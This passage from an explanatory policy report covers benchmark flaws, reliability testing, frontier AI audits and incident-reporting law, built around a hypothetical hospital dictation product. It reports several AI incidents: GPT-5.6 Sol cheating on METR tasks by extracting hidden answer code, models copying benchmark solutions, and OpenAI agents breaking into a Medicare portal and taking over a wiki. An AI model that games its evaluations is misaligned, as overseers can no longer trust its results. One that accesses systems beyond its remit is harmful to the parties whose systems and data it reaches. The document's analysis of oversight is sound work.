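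OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. If so, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken tasks, which is possible because some tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete solution passes.

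The exact share of broken tasks is uncertain. OpenAI's automated review found 200, and its human reviewers found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records. OpenAI competes on these tests, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the other findings also indicate that the test has problems.

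Cheating can change a result more than a faulty answer key can. In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates advanced AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* describes this as how long people would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

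METR got three very different results:

- about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule;
- about 71 hours if the cheating attempts are left out, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours;
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. A time horizon describes what a model can do half the time, which is far too unreliable for a drug dose, but a test of reliability would also require a choice about how to count cheating. For a hospital, cheating should count as failure, because a real patient's record has no hidden answer to find. A standard would have to set that rule before the test, since a provider would otherwise be tempted to choose the rule that favours its model.

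### What reliability engineering offers

Statisticians have studied failures in machines and ordinary software for decades. In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) examine which of their methods would work for AI. They wrote before today's chatbots, so most of their examples are self-driving cars and image recognition. They think an assessor must first define a failure, the conditions of use and a suitable measure of time, such as miles driven for a car or number of uses for a program.

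Their most useful idea for the hospitals is to separate how often a difficult situation occurs from how likely the system is to fail in it. Suppose the twelve hospitals dictate 1,000 notes a day in heavy background noise and 100 that mention a new drug. If the product garbles 0.1% of the noisy notes and 2% of those that mention the drug, it garbles three notes a day (1,000 × 0.001 + 100 × 0.02). If doctors start prescribing the drug five times as often, the number rises to eleven. The dictation firm can measure the failure rates, and each hospital can count its own notes of each kind.

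Hong and colleagues also discuss accelerated tests. Manufacturers run parts at high temperatures to make them fail sooner, and people testing AI can similarly use difficult inputs, such as photographs of identical twins for face recognition. If mumbled notes made errors 100 times more likely, 300 error-free mumbled notes would be as informative as 30,000 error-free ordinary ones. But it is hard to establish that the factor is 100 and that mumbling causes the same kinds of error that occur on the wards.

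Another method tracks whether failures become rarer as engineers fix faults. Hong and colleagues describe an analysis of how often self-driving test cars in California had to hand control to a human driver between December 2017 and November 2019. After adjusting for mileage, the rate fell at Waymo, Cruise and Pony.ai but stayed the same at Zoox. But Hong and colleagues warn that AI may contain errors nobody can remove, so its reliability may never approach 100% no matter how long testing continues.

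When a model is updated, an assessor might give some weight to evidence from the previous version, much as some researchers combine earlier evidence with road tests of self-driving cars. How much weight is reasonable depends on what the provider changed, which a hospital usually can't see. Public data are also scarce because model providers generally keep their reliability data private. California can publish self-driving test records because it requires companies to report them.

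### What could an assessor certify today?

Service availability is the easiest part of reliability to measure, because a request either gets an answer or it doesn't. An assessor could verify that 99.9% of last year's requests succeeded. Predicting next year's availability is harder because failures aren't independent, and one outage can cause millions of them. By the rule of three, a year without a major outage supports only the claim that such outages average fewer than three a year.

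An assessor could also certify a test procedure. The certificate would confirm that a firm had tested the model on enough notes from suitable wards, checked the answer key, fixed the scoring rules in advance and published the upper limit on the failure rate. It wouldn't guarantee any particular level of reliability, so the hospital would still have to decide whether the published limit was low enough.

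Certifying a model for a narrow use is more demanding but feasible. For dictation, an assessor can define a failure, sample real notes, name the model version and account for what happens after an error. Rabanser and colleagues argue that requirements should be stricter when no person checks the result, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. A dictation product whose notes a doctor reads before signing could therefore be allowed more errors than one that sends prescriptions straight to the pharmacy.

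The main weakness of certifying uses is that each certificate covers only one product. If 500 products run on the same model, one update can invalidate 500 certificates at once. Separate tests can also miss a rare fault in the shared model. Suppose the model garbles the dose in one note out of every 100,000, and each of the 500 firms checks 30,000 notes. About three quarters of the firms would find no error, and most of the others would find just one and might dismiss it as chance. If someone pooled the 500 firms' results, they would have about 150 examples of the error.

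That is a strong argument for certifying models. The provider knows when it is about to change the model, and a test at that point could protect every product that depends on it. Certifying models would also concentrate effort on the faults those products share.

The difficulty is deciding what to test. People use a general-purpose model for many different mixes of tasks, so a certificate that it fails "less than once in 10,000 tasks" would mean very little. Testing it on a million clean maths problems would not show how it handles drug names. Providers might also train their models on the tests, deliberately or not, which is why OpenAI now favours privately written ones.

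An assessor could reasonably certify that a fixed version of a dictation product garbles fewer than one dose per 10,000 notes on a stated kind of ward, but could not justify a single failure rate for a whole general-purpose model. The model's provider could instead run the same private tests before every update and publish the results for each type of task, so that a dictation firm could tell whether it needed to examine the update more closely.

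The firm would then need its own check. Running 3,000 notes after each update would give it about a 95% chance of seeing at least one error if the failure rate had jumped from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If the rate had only doubled, the firm would most likely see no errors.

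## What can audits find?

A dictation firm can test the model it rents, but it can't see how the provider prepares updates or whether anyone there acts on a failed test. An outside auditor may be able to see both, if the provider opens its records. But people call several different checks an "audit", and a provider could pass one of them even if its model garbles doses.

### Checking procedures, models and claims

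Suppose the provider updates the hospitals' model and announces that quality is unchanged, but the new version sometimes leaves out a dose.

An auditor who checks the provider's *procedures* needs its rules for updates, its release records and interviews with staff. She might discover that the rules require a dictation test and that nobody ran it. But if the rules don't mention dictation, she can only report that everyone followed them. This kind of audit catches careless work well, such as sending an update to every server at once, but it doesn't measure how often the model is wrong.

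A technical test of the model can measure that. The tester needs at least *black-box* access, which means being able to send the model inputs and read its answers. A tester who uses recordings from the wards will probably notice the missing doses, but one who tests only whether the model helps people make chemical weapons won't. *Grey-box* access also shows some of the model's workings, such as the reasoning it writes before an answer, and *white-box* access includes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that, even so, the worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower bound on how badly the system can behave. A test on a private copy of the model also misses faults in the servers that customers use.

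An auditor can also check a published *claim* if she has the data and methods behind it. Here she would ask for the tests that supported the announcement, and might find that none involved dictation. She would know that the claim was unsupported, but not that doses were missing. This check also misses anything the provider never claimed. An auditor can verify a precise claim, such as a figure for last year's availability, but Brundage and colleagues find that companies' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify.

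### The January 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues want to combine these checks. They define *frontier AI auditing* as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have deep but secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" covers general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best. The proposal focuses on developers that keep their models' weights private, and leaves out firms that only build on someone else's model, such as the dictation firm.

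The proposal focuses on developers because one improvement to a model benefits every product built on it. Its contributors include Bengio and staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI. Some of those organisations would gain work if companies adopted the proposal.

The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms that arise from how people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. A garbled dose would count as unintended behaviour, but an outage doesn't fit easily into any of the four categories. Brundage and colleagues also leave out structural risks, which come from the way AI changes society. One of their examples is that heavy use of AI could make society more vulnerable to power cuts. A region's dependence on one model is a similar risk, so an auditor could approve the model without asking how many hospitals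 would lose it at the same time.

One proposal is to have auditors judge the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might examine a provider's best-known model while hospitals use a cheaper one. After the audit, the provider might change a filter or the rule that routes requests, even though the model stays the same. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A well-protected API doesn't help much if a thief can copy the model's weights from a poorly guarded server.

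The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
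| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of the model's workings, internal records, interviews across the company | Careless safety work; selective use of favourable test results; departures from policy | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware suppliers |
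| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters a great deal for the hospitals because AAL-2 auditors check that the model they examine is the one customers get. This check is useful because evaluators have found providers switching to weaker models without notice when their servers were overloaded.

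Short audits can easily miss a fault that affects only some requests. If an auditor had sent 500 requests to Sonnet 4 when Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of them, about four would have been misrouted. The auditor could easily have taken any bad answers for ordinary mistakes.

Under the proposal, audit results would therefore expire. Each certificate would state which model version and safety settings it covers, and would lapse or drop to a lower level after a significant change. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as management about once or twice a year, review new releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the API automatically. This arrangement would suit a model that its provider updates every three months, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change must be to require a new audit.

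### What the proposal can't yet deliver

Frontier AI auditing in the full sense doesn't exist yet, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year, if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment, and they were uncertain about both dates.

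It is difficult to prove that a company has shown the auditor everything. A single employee can turn off a safety feature or carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick, and neither leaves much of a trace. Brundage and colleagues suggest rewards for whistleblowers and close accounting of how the company uses its computers. They also want cryptographic methods that would let a company prove a fact about its model without revealing the model. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software for confidential testing, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

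Auditors also need criteria to audit against, and no generally accepted criteria are detailed enough for frontier AI. Existing laws mostly require companies to have a safety policy but specify little about what it must contain. An auditor could therefore confirm that a provider follows its policy even if that policy is too weak to protect a hospital.

### What makes an outside audit credible?

For audits, Bengio cited the chapter by Raji, Costanza-Chock and Buolamwini on credible third-party audits. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which Raji also co-wrote, draws on audits in other fields to explain what can go wrong. Auditors lose their independence when the company selects, pays or employs them. They struggle to get access and have to work with vague standards. A nondisclosure agreement may also let the company decide whether anyone else sees the findings.

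The 2026 proposal tries to deal with each of these problems. It recommends that auditors' pay never depend on the result, that lead auditors own no shares in the company, and that people who move between auditors and developers wait before working on an audit. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst. The board would get the full report, while the public might see only a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

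The auditor would still work closely with the company, which could correct factual errors and fix problems before the report came out. This gets faults repaired quickly, but by some definitions the auditor would not be an outsider. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls auditors under contract to the developer *second-party* auditors, even if they come from a separate firm. By that definition, many of the proposed audits would be second-party. The same paper calls audits by researchers and civil society vital.

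The hospitals would benefit from both. A hospital association could test the shared model with its own recordings and publish the results without asking the provider, but it couldn't find out whether the provider had skipped a test before an update. The provider's own auditor could find that out, but might never think of testing dictation. Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, because companies' terms of use can make researchers fear losing their accounts or being sued.

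### New York's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to use automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The law shows what happened when a government made AI audits compulsory, though it isn't specifically about general-purpose models.

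The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. This can reveal unequal treatment, but it doesn't show whether the tool chooses good candidates, because a tool that picked people at random would have a ratio of about 1 for every group.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count by Groves and colleagues that found only nineteen audits linked to the law in its first six months. One reason is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An employer that publishes no audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't calculate a compliance rate from the nineteen audits.

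The audits that did appear are hard to compare. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules largely let auditors, or whoever sets their standards, decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, studied audits under the law while building software to automate them. They found problems with the reliability of the data, the choice of measures and which groups the audits included. Galdon Clavell founded the company that makes the software, so she has a stake in better audit rules but also direct experience of the existing ones.

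A law that applied to the providers of general-purpose models would be easier to enforce. Regulators can name the handful of companies that make the most capable models, but nobody knows which of New York's thousands of employers use a hiring tool.

### Have audits of general-purpose models led to repairs?

Few published cases show what audits can find. Brundage and colleagues report that two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. They mention this in a single sentence and don't identify the models or the problems. This is evidence that outsiders can find problems developers missed, but not that their tests have prevented many failures, or any joint failure.

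Tests of this kind also focus on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on whether models deceive people. A tester looking for these problems could find a security flaw that exposes every hospital using the model, but would probably not notice a missing dose.

Some outside reviews have examined a company's reasoning as well as its model. METR used test results and descriptions of safeguards to review Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work. Brundage and colleagues consider this review one of the first AAL-1 audits. OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise its risk assessment for gpt-oss, its open model, and showed them earlier drafts. Both reviews made it harder for the company to rely on a weak argument, but neither was about everyday reliability.

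A warning also has to reach someone who will act on it. OpenAI, for example, released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. An auditor who reports to the board may be harder to ignore than a tester who reports to the product team.

### Which audits does the law require?

Illinois has the strictest audit rule in the United States. Its SB 315 requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor once a year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must check whether the developer complies with the law and assess its internal controls. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports.

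This is mainly an audit of procedures. According to DLA Piper (2026), the law requires developers to publish and follow a framework for managing what it calls catastrophic risks. An auditor would therefore check whether a developer follows its own framework. The requirement doesn't set a limit on wrong answers or outages. Still, an auditor who found that a developer had skipped its safety tests might uncover habits that also cause ordinary faults.

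California doesn't require an independent audit of frontier developers, but it passed two laws in September 2026 on who may assess AI. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for designating *independent verification organisations*, expert bodies that assess AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes the framework as voluntary. Under an early draft, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but the legislature dropped that incentive.

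BSA, which represents software companies, welcomed an amendment confirming that developers do not have to use one of these organisations or undergo an audit to operate in California. It still called a single-state framework premature. The concern is reasonable if states adopt different rules for auditors, but waiting for a national system would leave customers with no official way to tell competent auditors from incompetent ones.

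The other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors directly. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Each report must describe any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The auditor must give the report to the company it audited, but a hospital would learn much more if the company also had to publish it.

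In the EU, the Code of Practice requires providers that signed it to have outside experts evaluate their most capable models, at least if they can find qualified experts. In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that ignored it might be embarrassed but would not be fined.

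### Can auditors be independent of the companies that pay them?

An auditor who depends on a company for future contracts has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their money from a few large clients. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat also suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the auditors.

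In other industries, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's yearly fees. If all clients paid the same amount, an auditor would need at least seven to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. An auditor that works only for frontier developers would struggle to find that many. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold, at least for now. At AAL-3, they want audit funding to come from sources other than the audited company, such as insurers, business customers or a fund run by a regulator.

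California's AB 1405 is less strict. Auditors may not check their own work or have a financial interest that would compromise their independence, but reasonable pay from the audited company doesn't count as a conflict in itself. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for twelve months after an audit. The final version bars the people doing the audit from negotiating or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor could finish a favourable report and apply for a job at the company immediately afterwards.

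Evaluators can depend on a company without taking a fee. In 2026 METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that the investigation used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI. The credits paid for computing, not salaries, and METR might not have been able to do the work without them. But evaluators who need free credits and early access to the next model have a reason to stay on good terms with its developer.

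Some critics worry that audits will mainly serve as public relations. *Outsider Oversight* compares the enthusiasm for companies' internal AI audits with corporate reporting on environmental and social responsibility, where conflicts of interest can also undermine audits. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) raises concerns that traditional auditing firms, share prices and venture capital are shaping the new industry. A company that can choose the scope, the auditor and what it publishes can usually get a flattering result.

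Brundage and colleagues share this worry and want an independent body to accredit auditors, inspect them and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. They also want each report to state its scope, its level of assurance and any access the company refused. Those rules would make it harder to present a three-week test of one model as proof that a whole company is safe. An unfavourable report that the company had to publish would be the clearest sign that audits are more than publicity.

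### Too few auditors, and too few independent ones

Specialised groups that evaluate frontier AI probably employ only a few hundred people full-time. If all developers demanded audits at the highest levels, there wouldn't be enough people to do them, though Brundage and colleagues think the lower levels are manageable. They suggest training academics for the work and pairing specialist evaluators with large accounting and security firms.

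Auditors that hire quickly can find it harder to stay independent. The people who know most about frontier models have often worked for a developer, and many own shares in one. AB 1405 forbids assigning people to an audit of work for which they had significant responsibility at the company within the past year. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees help with narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no stake in the company. That seems a sensible compromise while there are so few experts, as long as the audit report discloses everyone's interests.

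A small group of evaluators can also become a single point of failure, a term Brundage and colleagues use. In 2026, Meta and Google both had incidents during tests with the same outside firm, Irregular.

Adding auditors helps most if they don't all miss the same faults. Suppose each auditor overlooks one serious fault in five. If two auditors work independently, both overlook a given fault 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they use the same tests and miss the same faults, the figure stays at 20% no matter how many auditors are added.

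AI tools could create the same problem. The model METR used to investigate the Hugging Face attack came from the same family as one that took part in it. Models from the same provider tend to share errors, so a model checking a related model's work might overlook the mistakes an auditor most needs to find. Also using a model from another provider would reduce that risk, as would having people check a random sample of the records.

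## What do reporting requirements add?

An auditor may examine the hospitals' model once or twice a year, but doctors use it every day and will find faults that no test covered. Reporting the first missing dose can prevent later ones, because the provider can correct a shared model for everyone at once.

Hospitals that share a model can also find a fault sooner if they report errors to the same place. Suppose each of the twelve hospitals dictates 500 notes a day, and an update makes the model leave out the dose in one note in 1,000. If staff report one error in seven, a hospital that used the model alone would send its first report after about 14 days on average. With all twelve hospitals using the model and reporting to the same place, the first report would come after about 28 hours.

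Assuming that one in seven incidents gets reported is not especially pessimistic. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, found that staff had reported only about 14% of the cases in which hospital care harmed a patient. Often they had not thought of the event as something to report.

### From a missing dose to a repair

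Five things have to happen, and each can go wrong.

1. Someone detects the error. A doctor who rereads the note will probably see that a dose is missing, but a wrong dose that looks plausible may go straight to the pharmacy.
2. Someone reports it. The doctor has to suspect the product, not her own dictation, and know whom to tell. Many doctors would just correct the note and carry on.
3. Someone finds the cause. The dictation firm first has to rule out its own software. The provider may then struggle to reproduce the error, because the same recording can come out right the next time.
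4. Someone warns the other users. Until the repair is ready, they could check every dose by hand or call in the typists. But the provider may not know who they are, since the hospitals are customers of its customers.
5. The provider corrects the model. Reversing an update may take only hours, though it can upset products that already rely on the new version.

In the example, the model drops six doses a day across the region. If the first report arrives after 28 hours and the repair takes another week, the model will have dropped about 49 doses. If the investigation takes 30 days, the total is about 187. A warning on the second day would not reduce either total, but doctors would know to look for missing doses.

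Providers can also look for faults without waiting for complaints. OpenAI uses AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood was getting worse, and then to assess whether ChatGPT had caused it. A similar search could catch a loss of quality that nobody reports. But OpenAI's search covers only users whose settings let it use their conversations to improve its models, so it would miss faults at hospitals that opt out to protect patients' privacy.

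### Why did Australia wait 84 days?

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and read non-public files. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test, and it had already failed to get non-public data from another agency. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the following weeks from emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament.

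OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach. The company discovered it on 11 August during a review of billions of agent runs, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). OpenAI then took another 30 days to tell the Australian government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports the company's explanation that it had been "validating and investigating the facts".

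On 10 September OpenAI emailed a report of a security flaw to the public tip-off address of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agency checked that inbox once a day and often received hoaxes there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. The deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month.

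Nearly two thirds of the 84 days had therefore passed before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. A requirement to report within 15 days of discovery would have brought the warning forward by 15 days, and a 72-hour limit would have brought it forward by 27. Only closer monitoring of the agents could have shortened the first 54 days. Even if the email had been sent earlier, it could still have gone unread in the same inbox for a day and a half.

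This was a security breach by a company's own agent, not a shared model failing its customers. Still, the delay left a government server with a flaw that other attackers might have found. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said the time between detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If he is even roughly right, 30 days is a long time to check the facts before warning anyone.

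### Who has to report what?

The main laws differ most in what counts as an incident, but they also differ in who must report it. The EU's AI Act sets separate reporting duties for companies that sell high-risk systems and for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Code of Practice adds deadlines for those model providers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also apply to developers of the most capable models. Under DORA, the bank or insurer must report, even if its supplier was at fault.

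| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline | Must anyone tell users? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The seller, to a national authority | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Deployers, if the system breaks the Act's rules and needs correcting |
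| EU Code of Practice | Providers that signed it, to the AI Office | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Harm from a catastrophic risk; deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
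| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to a state office | Incidents similar to California's | 72 hours | No |
| DORA | Financial firms, to their supervisor | Major technology incidents, including outages | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after it notices | Clients, if the incident affects their financial interests |

These deadlines generally start when the company learns of an incident or decides that it had one. A company that is still validating the facts may argue that the deadline hasn't started to run. DORA limits this by setting one deadline from when the company classifies the incident and another from when it notices the problem. The Code of Practice instead addresses this by asking for a short first report, regular updates and a final report after the company has resolved the incident.

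The Medicare breach would probably not have met California's definition, because nobody was hurt. The Code's category of cybersecurity breaches comes closer to covering it, but reports under the Code go to the EU's AI Office, and OpenAI would not have been obliged to tell the Australian government. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent hadn't broken any current Australian law.

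### Would an ordinary outage count?

The AI laws usually don't require companies to report outages. The EU definition requires a disruption to be both serious and irreversible, and OpenAI's fifteen-hour outage of June 2025 was serious for its customers but not irreversible. California's SB 53 is even further from everyday failures. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. All twelve hospitals could lose dictation for a week without the harm coming near either threshold.

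A garbled dose could be reportable in the EU if it seriously harmed a patient and someone traced the harm to the model. If nurses caught a thousand garbled doses in time, the provider would not have to report any of them. A gradual loss of quality, such as Claude's in August 2025, is less likely to be reportable than a garbled dose, because each bad answer does little damage and it is hard to show which ones hurt someone.

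DORA instead bases reporting on the disruption itself. A bank has to report an incident that affects a critical service and crosses at least two of several thresholds, such as two hours of downtime or 10% of the service's clients. If a model outage stopped a bank's payment checks for three hours and affected 15% of the service's clients, the bank would have to report it. If the checks only became less accurate, it would be much harder to tell whether the incident had crossed a threshold.

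Hospitals in the EU may have a similar duty under NIS2, the general cybersecurity directive, which covers larger health providers and cloud companies. It requires an early warning within 24 hours of noticing a significant incident. NIS2 applies to a model's API only if the API counts as a cloud service. Even then, the hospital and the API provider may report to authorities in different countries, and somebody has to connect the two reports.

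The AI laws could borrow DORA's approach. A rule might require a provider to report any outage longer than two hours, or any update it reversed because of bad answers, and to estimate how many organisations each one affected. These reports would supply some of the figures missing from the providers' own accounts of their outages.

### Why pilots report their mistakes

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction while approaching Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

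The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the programme. The programme has since received more than two million reports.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System gives people several reasons to report. NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports. The FAA doesn't use a report as evidence against the person who filed it, unless the report describes a crime or an accident. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting within ten days. Analysts with experience as pilots or air traffic controllers read the reports, send urgent alerts to whoever can fix a hazard, and publish lessons in a monthly newsletter, so people can see that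 someone reads their reports.

It is much harder to show that the reports have reduced accidents. Fatal accidents have become far rarer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved. After the TWA crash, for instance, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they get too close to the ground, so the effect of the reports is difficult to isolate even for that type of crash. The number of reports isn't a good measure either, since it may rise because people make more mistakes or because they trust the reporting system more. Better evidence comes from individual hazards, such as a confusing chart, that somebody removed after analysts learned of them from a report.

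An AI version would probably work best for nurses, doctors and the provider's own engineers, who have the same fears as pilots. Companies have other reasons to keep quiet, such as lawsuits and lost customers. Anonymity also protects a company less when only a handful of providers exist and the description of a fault reveals which one it was.

### What 76 experts thought

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of experts on which measures would reduce the risks from large general-purpose models. Of the 303 people invited, 76 replied. They rated 27 measures against four types of risk, including disruption of critical sectors, and chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

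Experts rated incident reporting highest. Depending on the type of risk, 70% to 91% agreed that it would be effective, compared with 70% to 86% for risk assessments before release and 62% to 87% for outside audits before release. However, audits came first in the top-ten lists, with almost two thirds of the experts including them. Between 66% and 75% agreed that protecting whistleblowers, which might encourage engineers to report, would be effective. In their comments, several experts compared incident reporting to reporting in aviation and wanted it to include near misses.

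The survey records expert opinion, so even if 91% of experts agree that a measure would work, we don't know whether it would prevent half of all failures or one in a hundred. Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it, which are the conditions most in doubt. Only six of the 76 experts worked in industry, and about eight specialised in critical infrastructure. Several of the researchers, including Uuk, worked for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules.

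The question also combined incident reports with sharing information about security threats, and referred to disclosure to "appropriate stakeholders such as select governments". The high score therefore doesn't show that the experts wanted providers to warn hospitals.

### Too few reports, or too many

Companies that decide what to report tend to leave things out. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki, and company officials knew but did not disclose it. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI later said this wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported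 incidents months late.

On 16 September, six days after its email to Services Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's goals, instructions or safety rules. Any employee can flag a case. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* explains that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those that affect outsiders, have no fixed deadline. There may be good reasons to delay publication until the victim has fixed a flaw, but a private warning to the victim needs its own deadline. OpenAI also says that the reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs, so nobody can use them to calculate a failure rate.

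A law with a very broad definition would instead produce too many reports. One expert in the survey warned of information overload, and an authority that received every wrong answer from every chatbot would soon stop reading them. But duplicate reports are useful when many users share a model, because 50 similar complaints suggest a common cause. A form with fields for the model, its version, the time and the type of error would let a computer group them. Many hospitals couldn't provide the model or version, so the dictation firm would have to add them.

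Ordinary errors could sensibly go to the supplier and only patterns to the authority. In the example of the missing doses, the dictation firm would get a report roughly every 28 hours and would have to notify the provider after, say, the third similar one. The authority would hear about one fault instead of hundreds of notes.

### Can a company report without incriminating itself?

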